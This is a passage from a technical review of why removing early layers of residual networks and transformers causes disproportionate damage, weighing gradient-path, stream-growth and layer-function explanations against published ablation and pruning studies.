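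Fagnou, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Accelerated Training through Iterative Gradient Propagation Along the Residual Path*, avoid this problem by adding up the actual gradients. They write the gradient at each layer as an exact sum over paths, then train networks using only the terms from paths through at most k blocks. For a 110-layer image classifier with 54 blocks, k = 4 was enough to match ordinary training. With k = 0, every layer received the final gradient with no adjustment for the layers after it, as if P_l were I throughout, and accuracy on CIFAR-10 still reached 85%.

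This result concerns what a network needs in order to learn, and it doesn't show that P_l is close to I after training. Fagnou and colleagues found that the truncated gradient became less accurate during training and that longer paths supplied more of the total, although in their transformer the accuracy stayed mostly constant. Experimenters remove layers from trained networks, so the longer paths may matter more for removal than they did early in training.

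Fagnou and colleagues saw that transformer layers tend to learn to cancel part of their skip connection. For their two transformers, a small GPT-2-style model and RoBERTa, they therefore had to change how they divided each layer into a skip connection and a computed part. A layer that cancels part of its skip connection has a partly negative Jacobian J, so its factor I + J shrinks what passes through in some directions. A contribution in those directions counts for less when it has more layers ahead of it.

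These path sums are exact only for derivatives. *Jet Expansions of Residual Computation* (2024) uses a generalised form of Taylor expansion to extend them to the output of a nonlinear network. It splits a network of two blocks into four paths from input to output.

### Four small examples

A stream of two numbers is enough to show how later layers can alter a change. Let the contribution v and the final gradient g both be (1, 0). Without later layers, g · v is 1. The table gives g · (P v) when one or two layers follow.

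| Later layers | P v | Length of P v | g · (P v) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two layers, each with J = 0.5I | (2.25, 0) | 2.25 | 2.25 |
| Two layers, each with J = −0.5I | (0.25, 0) | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| One layer that gives the stream a quarter turn | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| A layer that copies the first number into the second, then one that subtracts the second from the first | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |

The first-order estimate of the removal cost is the negative of the last column. With these signs, the contribution raises the loss, so removing it would help. For a useful contribution, v would point the other way and all the signs would flip. Here it matters only whether the number is larger or smaller than 1.

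With J = 0.5I, each layer multiplies the change by 1.5, so two layers multiply it by 2.25. The four paths contribute 1, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.25 to that total. The explanation holds in this case because each additional layer of the same kind amplifies the change further, and a third would raise the factor to 3.375.

With J = −0.5I, each layer halves the change. The four paths through two layers contribute 1, −0.5, −0.5 and 0.25, which add up to 0.25. The later layers suppress the change, so removing an early layer does less harm with each layer that follows it.

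If the factor I + J has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), it is a quarter turn that moves (1, 0) to (0, 1). The change keeps its length but ends up at a right angle to g, so to first order it has no effect on the loss. An experimenter who measured only how far the final stream moved would record a large effect.

In the last row, J_1 has the rows (0, 0) and (1, 0), and J_2 has the rows (0, −1) and (0, 0). The first layer turns (1, 0) into (1, 1), and the second turns (1, 1) into (0, 1). The direct path supplies 1, the path through both layers supplies −1, and the other two paths supply 0, so the terms cancel and the total is zero. If either layer acted alone, g · (P v) would still be 1. Testing one layer at a time would therefore show no weakening of the contribution, even though the two layers together remove its whole effect on the loss.

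Real layers combine all these effects, in streams of thousands of numbers. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) describes the limit on a change's size as a product of factors that alternately shrink and enlarge it. The paper leaves open whether this product grows or shrinks in trained networks. *Dynamics of the Transformer Residual Stream* (2026) measured such products in language models and found that they amplify a few directions and suppress the rest.

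### Evidence for and against

In the best version of this explanation, Abbes and colleagues argue that the residual design creates a bias towards the input, because early contributions pass through more blocks and help to build the representations that all the later layers work on. They acknowledge that later layers can amplify, suppress, rotate or cancel a change, so early layers don't have to dominate. A small average tendency to amplify would be enough to create the bias, since it compounds. If every layer enlarged the change by 10%, a contribution from the first of 36 layers would end up 28 times as large as an equal one from the last.

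Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *AG-REPA*, make the same argument for a transformer that generates speech and other sounds. They use the same downstream product and describe a "Butterfly Effect", but they call the analysis a "mechanistic motivation rather than a proof". Their model turns noise into sound over a series of time steps, predicting at each step how the signal should change. They set each layer's contribution to zero in turn and measured how much the prediction changed. The first three layers had a large effect at every time step, and layers 16 to 24 had little effect.

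These results fit the explanation, and they come from a very different kind of model from those that predict text. But the number of later layers can't explain why layers 6 to 12 had a large effect only from about 40% to 70% of the way through the process, since the same number of layers follows them at every time step. Something else must have changed, such as the size of these layers' contributions or how the later layers responded. Zhang and colleagues also measured how far the prediction moved, not how much worse it became, so their test could not detect a harmless rotation like the quarter turn.

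This explanation fits other networks less well. In a residual image classifier, the damage from removing an early block is no more noticeable than the damage from removing most late blocks, even though up to 53 blocks follow the early one. Mamba-370m and Mamba-790m both have 48 layers, but the first layer's share of the total damage from removing layers is about three times as large in one model as in the other.

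Abbes and colleagues give two reasons why Mamba should differ from transformers. The first is that every Mamba layer reads the current token through a learned gate, so no single layer brings in the input. The second is that the recurrence makes signals fade with distance. Both reasons are weak. A Mamba layer gets its token from the residual stream, just as a transformer layer does. The recurrence runs along the text inside each layer, while the effect of removing a layer travels from layer to layer, through skip connections and factors of the form I + J. A contribution near the input passes through more layers in Mamba too, so this alone cannot explain why transformers have the larger spike.

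The size of the spike is the hardest thing to explain this way. Suppose all 36 layers made equal contributions and each later layer enlarged a change by 10%. The first layer would then account for about 9% of the total damage from removal, compared with 60% in Qwen3-8B. If the damage declined steadily with depth, the first layer could reach 60% only if its contribution grew by a factor of about 85 trillion on its way to the output.

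If growth varied from layer to layer, it would not need to be so extreme everywhere, but the growth at a single layer would still have to explain nearly the whole gap between the first two layers. If it doesn't, the contributions of those two layers must differ in size or content.

### A bound that amplification weakens

Abbes and colleagues also offer a theorem. It gives a lower limit on the share of the total removal cost that falls in the first half of the network:

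early share ≥ k / (k + L(1 + b)^L).

Here k is the assumed ratio of the size of the first contribution to the size of the later ones, and b is an upper limit on the norm of every layer's Jacobian. This norm is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a small change. The theorem uses only the first-order estimate.

The proof compares the first layer with all later layers. Removing a later layer changes the loss by at most the size of its contribution times the largest possible gradient times the largest possible amplification, which is at most (1 + b)^L. Adding up L such layers gives the term L(1 + b)^L. For the first layer, the proof gets a lower bound from the direct path, which skips every later layer. An extra assumption ensures that the direct effect on the loss is at least a fixed fraction of the contribution's size. Since the first layer belongs to the first half, its share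 is also a lower bound for the first half's share.

For a network with L = 36, like Qwen3-8B, the bound gives these values:

| Largest Jacobian norm, b | Guaranteed early share if k = 10 | k needed to guarantee 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 22% | 54 |
| 0.05 | 4.6% | 313 |
| 0.1 | 0.9% | 1,669 |
| 0.5 | 0.00001% | 118 million |

With k = 10 and b = 0.1, the theorem guarantees a share of at least 0.9%, while the first layer's measured share in Qwen3-8B is 60%. The measurement is consistent with this lower limit, but the limit is too low to explain it. The value b = 0.1 is also optimistic, because b has to cover the direction that each layer stretches most, in every layer and on every input.

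The guarantee also gets weaker as b rises, so amplification counts against early layers in this theorem. In the informal argument, early contributions matter more because later layers can amplify them. The theorem reverses this because its proof gives the competitors the greatest possible amplification and the first layer none. Abbes and colleagues present this separation as the correction of a double-counting error in an earlier version. They don't mention that it also removes passage through later layers as a reason for early concentration, which now enters only through k.

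The proof hardly uses the first layer's position. If any other layer, such as layer 20, had a contribution k times as large as every other layer's, and its direct effect on the loss met the same condition, the same steps would guarantee it the same share.

For any fixed k, the bound vanishes as L grows, even when b is zero and the later layers don't respond at all, although Abbes and colleagues write that their assumption about the first layer prevents this. With k = 10 and b = 0, the guaranteed share falls from 22% at 36 layers to 11% at 80. The measured share shows no such decline, and is 61% in the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B.

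### What the proof assumes about cancellation

The extra assumption about the direct path has the wrong sign. As printed, it requires the first contribution to point along the loss gradient on average, so its direct effect would be to raise the loss. A useful contribution should point against the gradient. Adding the missing minus sign to the first-order formula and reversing this condition fixes the error without changing the bound.

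A more serious gap is that the proof ignores cancellation by the other paths. The assumption covers only g · v_1, the effect of the first contribution along the direct path, and the remaining paths can cancel that effect in the total, g · (P_1 v_1). In the cancellation example above, g · v is 1 and g · (P v) is 0. Cancellation can also build up gradually when b is small. With 35 later layers that each have J = −0.1I, the direct effect is 1 and the total is 0.025, although each Jacobian has a norm of only 0.1.

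The theorem could close the gap only by assuming that the first contribution's total effect stays large after all the later layers have responded. But an explanation of why removing the first layer raises the loss as much as it does should show much of this rather than assume it. The size of an early contribution's effect on the loss depends on how the later layers respond, and a proof that rules out cancellation in advance cannot test those responses.

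### Whether anyone measured k

Abbes and colleagues describe k as verified empirically, citing as evidence that transformers concentrate about 62% of the total removal cost in the first layer. This argument is circular because it uses the concentration of removal cost as evidence for the sizes of the contributions, when the theorem is supposed to derive the concentration from those sizes. To verify k, they would need the lengths of the first layer's contribution and of the later ones, and they report neither.

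The nearest measurement in their paper suggests the opposite, if anything. They ranked layers by the size of their activations and by how much removing each one hurt, then compared the rankings. The average correlation across transformers was −0.35, so removing layers with larger activations tended to hurt less. The first layer could be an exception, since a rank correlation over dozens of layers is very weak evidence about that one. But the result doesn't support the idea that larger activations make a layer's removal hurt more.

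Near its end, the proof also changes what k means by absorbing two other constants into it: the largest gradient, and the fraction of the first contribution that acts directly on the loss. The k in the final formula is therefore smaller than the ratio of sizes, possibly much smaller. If the first contribution were ten times as large as the others, but the cosine of its angle to the useful direction were 0.05, the k in the formula would be at most 0.5. Even with b = 0, the guaranteed share at 36 layers would be about 1.4%.

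The theorem also describes a different layer from the one measured. It assumes that no path bypasses the first function, and it identifies that function's contribution with the embedding, the vector that represents each token when it enters the network. Removing the embedding would leave the network with no input. But the measured layer 0 is a transformer block with a skip connection, so the embedding remains in the stream when an experimenter removes that block. Since the first block isn't the only source of the input, something else must explain why removing it hurts so much.

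The ratio would be easy to measure directly. *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?* (2025) already plots contribution sizes, relative to the stream, in Llama 3.1 70B. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, cite measurements in Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 showing much smaller contributions in the second half of the network than in the first. These measurements make a value of k above 1 more plausible, but they compare the two halves, while the theorem needs the first contribution to be k times as large as the largest later one, including those from the other early layers.

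Results from at least one model give reason to doubt that. In Llama-3.1-8B, Gahtan and colleagues found that the length of the stream at the first token of a text peaks at 310 times the normal length at layer 2. If a layer after the first adds most of that length, its contribution at this token could be far larger than the first layer's. Whether k is above 1 could then depend on whether the average includes the first token.

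Abbes and colleagues propose changing a transformer so that every layer receives the embedding directly, which would help separate the effect of the input from the effect of depth. Their theory predicts that the damage from removing a layer would then no longer be concentrated in the early layers. The first layer would still have as many layers after it, so similar damage at every depth would be strong evidence that the number of later layers had not caused the spike. They list this test as still open.

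## Second explanation: later layers add little to a stream that has grown large

A layer's contribution may matter less if the stream was already large when the layer added to it. In a pre-norm transformer, the norm of the stream grows with depth, but normalisation gives every layer an input of the same size. If the contributions also stay about the same size, each one makes up a smaller part of the stream than the one before. According to this explanation, removing a late layer does little harm because that layer changed the stream only slightly.

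### Why the stream grows

In a stream of thousands of numbers, two unrelated vectors are almost always close to a right angle, so the squared length of their sum is about the sum of their squared lengths. For example, adding (0, 4) to (3, 0) gives (3, 4), whose length is √(9 + 16) = 5 rather than 7. After L unrelated contributions of length 1, the stream is therefore about √L long, so 100 of them give a length of only about 10. To overwrite this stream, the next layer would need an output about √L long, as Franke, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformers*.

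Many papers report the variance of the stream instead of its length. If the entries average zero, the variance is the average squared entry, which is the squared length divided by the number of entries. So if the length grows as √l, the variance grows in proportion to l.

Normalisation makes each layer less sensitive to a given change in the stream as the stream grows. Suppose a layer scales its input to length 1 before computing. If the stream is (10, 0), adding (0, 1) moves the normalised input from (1, 0) to about (0.995, 0.0995), a change of about 0.1. If the stream is (100, 0), the same addition moves the normalised input by only 0.01. Normalisation divides a small sideways change by the stream's length, and it removes a change along the stream's direction, since (10, 0) and (11, 0) both become (1, 0).

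The Jacobian J of a late layer thus contains a division by a large number, so the layer's factor in the downstream product, I + J, is close to I unless large weights make up for the division. The normalisation after the last layer also divides the direct effect of every contribution on the output by the length of the final stream.

### The drift towards the identity

*Batch Normalization Biases Residual Blocks Towards the Identity Function in Deep Networks* (De and Smith, 2020) derives how the stream grows in image classifiers that use batch normalisation, which rescales each feature to variance 1 across a batch of images. The derivation applies before training, when the weights are random.

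The input to the first block has variance 1. Inside each block, batch normalisation sets the variance to 1, the next step halves the average square by replacing negative numbers with zero, and the random weights double it back to 1. Each block's contribution therefore has variance 1, however large the stream is. Because the weights average zero, the contribution is uncorrelated with the stream, and the two variances add. The input to block l has a variance of about l, so the block supplies 1/(l + 1) of the variance of its output, which is a half for the first block and a hundredth for the 99th. Late blocks come close to the identity function, which returns its input unchanged.

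Without normalisation, each block adds a contribution with the same variance as the stream it receives. The stream's variance therefore doubles at every block, much faster than before, but each block still supplies half the variance of its output. A growing stream makes late blocks weak only if their contributions grow more slowly than the stream does.

De and Smith considered the drift a benefit, because blocks close to the identity pass signals and gradients through a deep network without distorting them much. To test this, they removed batch normalisation and multiplied each block's contribution by a learned number that started at 1/√d, where d is the number of blocks. A 1,000-layer network trained this way classified 94.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 94.6% for one with batch normalisation. When the number started at 1, even a 100-layer network failed to train.

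This shows that small contributions help at the start of training, but not how much a trained network depends on each block. The classifiers in which Veit and colleagues found a nearly flat profile also use batch normalisation. If their late blocks began with less influence than their early ones, the difference did not appear in test error after training.

For transformers, *Transformers Get Stable* (2024) derives the same linear growth in variance under pre-norm and notes that blocks near the output can affect the stream much less. *ResiDual* (2023) assumes that the layers' contributions are independent and calculates that the last of N layers changes each entry of the normalised output by an amount of order 1/√N.

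### A square-root model

An idealised model shows how the growth of the stream affects a layer's contribution on its way to the output. It assumes that all contributions are independent with equal variance and that each layer applies a random linear map to its normalised input, and it leaves out the embedding. No trained transformer meets these conditions.

Let each contribution have length 1, so that the stream after layer j has length √j. Suppose this stream contains a small change of length d. Normalisation divides the change by √j, so the contribution of layer j + 1 changes by about d/√j, in an unrelated direction. Squared lengths add, so d² becomes d²(1 + 1/j). From layer l to the output, the squared change is multiplied by

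(1 + 1/l)(1 + 1/(l+1)) ... (1 + 1/(L−1)) = L/l.

Each factor equals (j + 1)/j, so everything cancels except the first denominator and the last numerator. The change itself grows by √(L/l). For a network of 32 layers, the model gives these values:

| Layer | Growth on the way to the output | Size relative to the stream, when added and at the output |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.7 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.0 | 0.71 |
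| 4 | 2.8 | 0.50 |
| 16 | 1.4 | 0.25 |
| 31 | 1.02 | 0.18 |

The last column has only one set of numbers because the stream and the change grow by the same factor. A contribution has a relative size of 1/√l when layer l adds it. At the output, the change has length √(L/l) and the stream has length √L, so the relative size is still 1/√l.

In this model, the first two explanations therefore describe the same calculation. The first layer's contribution matters most because 31 later layers amplify it or, equivalently, because the stream was still small when the layer added it. Adding the two effects together would count one advantage twice.

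The advantage follows a power law, which is much weaker than steady compounding. In the square-root model, the second layer enlarges a change by 41% but the last layer enlarges it by only 1.6%, and the total growth over 31 later layers is 5.7-fold. If each of those layers enlarged the change by 10%, the total would be about 19-fold.

A power law falls too slowly with depth to produce the measured spike at the first layer. If the damage from removing a layer were proportional to the relative size of its contribution, the first layer of a 36-layer network would account for 9% of the total damage. If the damage grew with the square of that size, which is more plausible for a well-trained network whose first-order effects average close to zero, the first layer would account for 24%. The measured share in Qwen3-8B is 60%. Counting the embedding as a contribution that precedes the first layer lowers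 the two predictions to 7% and 16%.

Under the square law, the model also predicts that removing the second layer does half as much damage as removing the first. But in several of the transformers that Abbes and colleagues tested, the second layer is not among the most damaging to remove.

Even when layers' contributions differ in size, the effect of removing a layer depends only on how large its contribution was relative to the stream when the layer added it. This is because a layer with weights twice as large adds twice as much to the stream and also responds twice as strongly to any change in it, so the stream and the change still grow by the same factor. If every contribution were 0.3 times as long as the stream it joined, the stream would grow exponentially, about fourfold over 32 layers, and removing a layer would have the same effect at every depth.

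Trained networks may partly compensate for the growth of the stream. In a 0.5-billion-parameter model, Franke and colleagues found that later layers received larger streams, and they suggest that these layers also produce larger outputs, which maintains their influence. The larger outputs probably come from the gain, a learned multiplier in each normalisation step. The weights are less free to grow because most training includes weight decay, a penalty that keeps them small.

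### What trained transformers add to the stream

In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts ran trained models on ten school mathematics problems and divided the length of each layer's contribution by the length of the stream that layer received. They did the same for the attention and MLP parts separately.

In Llama 3.1 70B, the ratio stayed fairly steady through the first half of the network, dropped sharply near the middle, most of all for attention, and rose again in the last few layers. For 80 layers, the square-root model instead predicts most of the fall in the first half, with ratios of 0.32 at layer 10, 0.16 at layer 40 and 0.11 at layer 80. Late contributions are relatively small, as the second explanation requires, but uniform accumulation of unrelated vectors doesn't explain why the drop occurs near the middle.

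The directions of the contributions also change at the middle of the network. In the first half, apart from some of the earliest layers, contributions tend to point slightly against the stream and so erase some of what is there, while in the second half they tend to point along the stream and strengthen it. The contributions are therefore not independent of the stream, and what the layers do also seems to change halfway.

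Csordás and colleagues then skipped one layer at a time and measured how much the contributions of the later layers changed. Skipping a layer in the first half of the network changed them considerably, and much more than skipping one in the second half. They also skipped a layer only for the tokens up to a chosen point, and for most layers in the second half this had almost no effect on the computation at later tokens. Early layers thus seem to produce information that the model uses again, both in later layers and at later tokens.

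The Qwen 3 models follow the pattern less closely. Their later contributions are steadier, especially in the 14-billion-parameter model. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the early layers contribute less relative to the stream than the late ones do. The first layer still accounts for 60% of the total damage from removal in this model, the same share as in the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models. A gradual fall in relative size therefore can't explain the spike at the first layer, which is just as large when relative size rises with depth.

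The first layer could still be a special case. For the Qwen models and two of the Llama models, the published plots stop at a ratio of 1.5, so they don't show the size of any larger ratio. Suppose the embedding is so short that the first layer supplies nearly the whole stream, while each of the 35 later layers adds a vector 0.15 times as long as the stream. If damage grew with the square of relative size, the first layer would account for 56% of it, and the other layers would share the rest equally. The result would be a spike followed by a flat profile, much like the measured one. This is only an illustration, and removing nearly the whole stream is far too large a change for the linear model to be reliable. But a short embedding could produce this profile, which gradual growth cannot.

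### Protein models

*From Words to Amino Acids* (Siji, Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the skipping experiments on 26 protein language models from seven families. These models learn to predict the amino acids in a protein. Some read the sequence in one direction, as most chatbots do, while others fill in hidden positions using the amino acids on both sides.

The second kind has no "later" tokens, so Siji and colleagues hid 15% of the positions, skipped a layer at randomly chosen positions, and measured the effect at hidden positions where the layer had not been skipped. Skipping an early layer usually changed later computation much more than skipping a late one. In ESM2, a family of models with up to 15 billion parameters, this difference was already visible at 35 million parameters and increased with model size. In the largest model, skipping many of the layers in the second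 half had little effect on the layers after them.

The pattern is therefore not limited to human language or next-word prediction. But all five families that don't predict in one direction also have a group of early layers with little effect. In ESM3, which works with protein structure as well as sequence, the weakest effects are mainly in the first half. If only the stream's length mattered, the layers nearest the input would have the most influence, because the stream is shortest there. The weak early layers suggest that a layer's function, or the way later layers use its output, can outweigh the advantage of an early position.

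All these experiments measure changes inside the network, which need not affect the loss. A late layer also has fewer layers after it to affect, so it can be expected to have a weak effect on later computation even if its contribution goes straight to the output and improves the prediction.

### Pruning and the curse of depth

Interest in weak late layers came partly from pruning, which deletes parts of a trained model to reduce the computation it needs. *The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) credits two 2024 studies with showing that performance drops sharply when early layers are removed but not when deep layers are. The studies are *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers* by Gromov and colleagues and *ShortGPT* by Men and colleagues. According to Csordás and colleagues, Gromov's team could remove half of a model's layers with little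 effect on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering many subjects, but doing so severely damaged performance on mathematics.

The difference between the tasks is a reason for caution, because loss can rise a lot without a matching drop in a multiple-choice score. In the *Structural Sensitivity* experiments, removing layers from the end of the network raised perplexity sharply. Some blocks of late layers can be removed with little effect on some tests, but this does not hold for the loss in general.

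An earlier paper, *Mix-LN* (2024), argued that because pre-norm places no limit on the stream, contributions accumulate and each block's derivative approaches the identity. Sun and colleagues developed this argument into what they call the curse of depth. They removed single layers from pre-norm models in the Llama 2, DeepSeek and Qwen3 families, without retraining, and tested the results on MMLU. Removing any one of many layers beyond the 18th had minimal effect, and a few removals even improved the score.

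They also measured the angle between the stream at different depths, on a scale where 1 is a half turn. In DeepSeek-7B, the angle fell below 0.2, or 36 degrees, after the 18th layer. Small contributions to a long stream would produce a small angle, but so would contributions of any size that point along the stream. The angle alone therefore can't show that the stream's length is responsible.

### Does changing the growth change the profile?

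All of this evidence is correlational. If the growth of the stream causes the uneven profile, changing the growth should change the profile. Sun and colleagues tested this in two experiments on models with 130 million parameters.

One experiment compared two trained models that differed only in where they normalised. In the pre-norm model, removing most layers after the first caused a negligible drop in accuracy on school science questions. The harm therefore spiked at the first layer and was nearly flat after it, rather than declining gradually with depth. In the post-norm model, which rescales the stream after each addition, removing early layers did little harm and removing deep layers did much more. BERT-Large, an older post-norm model, also depended more on its deep layers.

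The placement of normalisation therefore affects the profile. This is strong evidence that the profile isn't a fixed property of residual networks, but it doesn't show that stream growth is the cause. Post-norm also changes how gradients reach the early layers, so those layers may have learned less. In the idealised model, if each layer added a contribution as long as the rescaled stream, all contributions would have the same relative size and the profile would be flat. Stream growth alone could therefore explain why removing early layers no longer hurts more under post-norm, but not why the pattern reverses, which suggests that something like the change in gradients is involved.

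In the other experiment, which tests the mechanism more directly, Sun and colleagues kept pre-norm but multiplied the normalised input of layer l by 1/√l, a method they call LayerNorm Scaling. This halves the fourth layer's input and reduces the sixteenth layer's to a quarter. During training, the variance in the final layer reached up to 175 in the ordinary model, while scaling held it to about 25. With scaling, the damage from removing single layers was more even across depth, and removing deep layers lowered accuracy more than before. Perplexity also improved, from 26.73 to 25.76, and from 17.02 to 15.71 in a 1-billion-parameter model.

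The second explanation needs causal evidence, and this is less clear evidence than it first appears, because it is hard to see why reducing a late layer's input should make that layer stronger. In the idealised model, it makes the layer weaker. Contributions would shrink as 1/√l, a larger reduction than the stream's, so layer 32 would add a vector of relative size 0.09 instead of 0.18.

The theory in the paper has the same difficulty. Sun and colleagues bound the network's derivative by a product with one factor per layer. Without scaling, each factor is 1 + A/σ plus a smaller term, where σ is the square root of the variance and A depends on the weights. The closer a factor is to 1, the closer the layer is to the identity. Scaling changes A/σ to A/(lσ). With the variances measured at the final layer, this term is about A/13 without scaling and A/(5l) with it. For the same A, the scaled final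 layer is therefore closer to the identity in any network of more than two layers. Scaling can strengthen that layer only if training then gives it larger weights. The improvement may well be real, but it would come from how the network learns rather than directly from a smaller stream.

(The paper's abstract says that variance grows exponentially under pre-norm. Its own formula multiplies the variance by 1 + 1/σ at each layer, and this factor approaches 1 as σ grows, which rules out exponential growth.)

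Another comparison supports the same conclusion. Sun and colleagues also tried applying the 1/√l factor to the outputs of the attention and MLP parts instead of their inputs. If these parts were linear, the two versions would be identical and would limit the stream's growth equally. In the real model, scaling the outputs lowered perplexity only from 26.73 to 26.53, losing most of the gain from scaling the inputs.

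Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) did not reproduce the effect on late layers in *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* They trained models of 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters with and without LayerNorm Scaling. For each model, they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by how much skipping each layer changes predictions for later tokens. Scaling lowered the score at both sizes, so the scaled models relied less on their late layers. The scaled models also reached their best accuracy at an earlier layer than the ordinary models did. Scaling barely changed the loss, which went from 2.18 to 2.16 in the smaller model and from 1.96 to 1.97 in the larger one.

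The two teams measured different things. A depth score based on later tokens misses whatever late layers do for the current token, which could be most of what they do. Kapl and colleagues also trained for much longer, on 200 and 400 billion tokens, compared with 2.2 billion for Sun and colleagues' 130-million-parameter model. Perhaps ordinary training eventually has the same effect that scaling has early on. For now, the claim that limiting the stream's growth evens out the removal profile rests on one small model and one accuracy test.

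Kapl and colleagues made late layers matter more without changing the normalisation. They started training with a shallow model and repeatedly inserted copies of its middle layers until it reached full depth. Skipping late layers then reduced accuracy substantially more than in a model trained at full depth from the start. On a task that requires tracking the values of variables, the ordinary 24-layer model reached its final accuracy by layer 18, while the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Models with the same final design can therefore use their depth differently, which means pre-norm alone doesn't determine how much removing a layer hurts at each depth.

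In *When Does Sparsity Mitigate the Curse of Depth in LLMs*, Muhtar, Song and colleagues (2026) trained pre-norm models with 12, 16, 24 and 32 layers, keeping the width and other settings the same. They replaced each layer with the best linear approximation to it and called the layer effective if this raised the loss by more than 10%.

| Layers | Effective layers | Share effective | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
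| 12 | 12 | 100% | 13.72 |
| 16 | 13 | 81% | 13.65 |
| 24 | 15 | 63% | 13.53 |
| 32 | 18 | 56% | 13.47 |

As depth increased, the variance of the final stream rose and the share of effective layers fell. (The paper's text gives a fall from 75% to 53%, which doesn't match the counts in its table.) The paper also reports that stronger weight decay and other changes that reduce the amount of active computation tend to go with lower variance and more effective layers, which it describes as an association. Its test for effective layers differs from removal, because a layer that does essential but nearly linear work would count as ineffective.

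Each layer should also matter less in a deeper model simply because more layers share the work. *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026) finds that loss falls in inverse proportion to depth, probably because many layers do similar work and average out one another's errors. Removing one layer from a deeper model would then do less harm, whether or not the stream had grown. This averaging can explain why many layers are dispensable, but not why the first layer is an exception.

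Limiting the stream's growth doesn't always help very deep models. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compares designs with up to 512 layers and reports that LayerNorm Scaling gets worse beyond 96 layers, while plain pre-norm keeps improving until 256. These results measure loss after training, not the effect of removing a layer, but they make it less likely that the stream's growth is the main reason later layers add little.

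### Small contributions that still matter

A small contribution can have a large effect if the loss is sensitive to its direction. Suppose a model must choose between two tokens, and the correct token's score exceeds the other's by 20 times the second number in the normalised stream. Before the last layer the stream is (10, 0), so the scores are tied and each token has a probability of 0.5.

| Last layer's contribution | Length relative to the stream | Probability of the correct token | Removal cost |
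|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.88 | 0.57 |

The contribution (5, 0) only lengthens the stream, and the final normalisation undoes that. The contribution (0, 1) is a fifth as long and turns the stream by less than six degrees, yet it greatly improves the prediction. A contribution's relative size limits how far it can turn the stream, but the loss depends on the direction in which the stream turns.

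Late layers are well placed to use such directions because few or no layers come between them and the output. Measurements by Csordás and colleagues fit this. In Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half had little effect on later layers but still changed the probabilities for the current token, and by this measure the late layers mattered as much as the early ones. The researchers interpret this to mean that the second half of the network makes many small, largely independent adjustments to the prediction.

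That result is consistent with other studies in which removing late layers did little harm. Csordás and colleagues recorded the largest change at any token in ten problems, while the other studies averaged the harm over many tokens. A late layer that is vital for one token in a thousand would score high on the first measure and low on the second. The first measure also counts a change in probabilities the same whether it improves or worsens the prediction.

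## Third explanation: some layers do work that others cannot replace

Removing the first layer of a transformer does far more damage than removing the second. Neither the number of later layers nor the growth of the residual stream explains a gap that large. A third explanation is that the damage depends on what the removed layer computes. If the rest of the network relies on a result that only one layer produces, removing that layer does a lot of damage at any depth.

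### Deleting and swapping layers

Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, began with two experiments on four GPT-2 and four Pythia models, which have 12 to 48 layers and up to 6.9 billion parameters. In one, they deleted one layer at a time, and in the other, they swapped each pair of neighbouring layers, so that layer 5, for example, ran before layer 4. They compared each altered model's predictions with the intact model's on a million tokens of text.

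The altered models generally kept 72% to 95% of the original accuracy, and models with more layers were more robust. Deleting or swapping the first layer, however, was catastrophic and left the models' predictions spread thinly over many tokens. Swapping the last two layers did similar damage in Pythia but left GPT-2's predictions largely unchanged.

In the middle of the network, swapping two layers hurt less than deleting one. The same happens in the earlier three-layer example. Running layer 2 before layer 1 lowers the output from 4 to 3 and raises the loss by 3, whereas deleting layer 1 raises the loss by 19.25 and deleting layer 2 raises it by 8. After a swap, both layers still contribute, though each receives a slightly wrong input. If two linear layers have Jacobians A and B, the two orders give (I + B)(I + A) and (I + A)(I + B), which differ only by BA − AB. A swap therefore tests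 how much the order of neighbouring layers matters.

Swapping layers 0 and 1 removes no layer and keeps the network's depth the same, so the damage must come from layers computing on the wrong input. Layer 1 now works on raw embeddings, and layer 0 works on a stream that already contains layer 1's output. But a swap can't fully separate a layer's special work from the size of its contribution, because large contributions also make order matter more. Lad and colleagues suspect that order matters at both ends of the network because the layers there change the stream so much.

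### Four proposed stages

From these results and further measurements, some of which included Microsoft's Phi models, Lad and colleagues proposed that language models work in four stages.

| Stage | Position | Proposed work | Evidence apart from removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detokenization | First layers | Combine neighbouring tokens into words and names | Attention focuses more on the previous five tokens, and its outputs are larger relative to those of the MLPs |
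| Feature engineering | Up to about halfway | Build up information about meaning | Other studies can read more facts from the stream, but predictions of the next token barely improve |
| Prediction ensembling | Second half | Turn this information into candidate next tokens | Neurons that promote particular tokens appear near the midpoint and are most common about 85% of the way through |
| Residual sharpening | Last few layers | Remove features and candidates that are no longer useful | Neurons that suppress tokens outnumber those that promote them, and MLP outputs are largest |

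Lad and colleagues followed the prediction through the network with the logit lens, which applies the model's output step to the residual stream after an intermediate layer. They also looked at single components and found an attention head in layer 2 of Pythia 2.8B that moves information from the earlier tokens of a four-token word to its last token, as detokenization requires.

The evidence for ensembling is weaker. Lad and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict from neuron activity whether the next token would end in "-ing". Classifiers that used several neurons did better than those that used one, and sometimes better than the model itself. But several neurons carry more information than one, so this would probably happen even if the model did not combine their outputs in the proposed way.

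Lad and colleagues call the evidence tentative and say that the stages overlap. They also average over many tokens, which could hide differences in how the network processes different kinds of token.

### What is special about the entry

A transformer first looks up each token's vector in an embedding table, so "York" gets the same vector after "New" as after "Duke of". Layer 0 is the first layer that can make the vector depend on context, and every later layer was trained with layer 0's output already in the residual stream. If layer 0 is removed, layer 1 receives an input unlike those it had in training. Removing a middle layer changes the next layer's input much less if the stream is similar before and after that middle layer.

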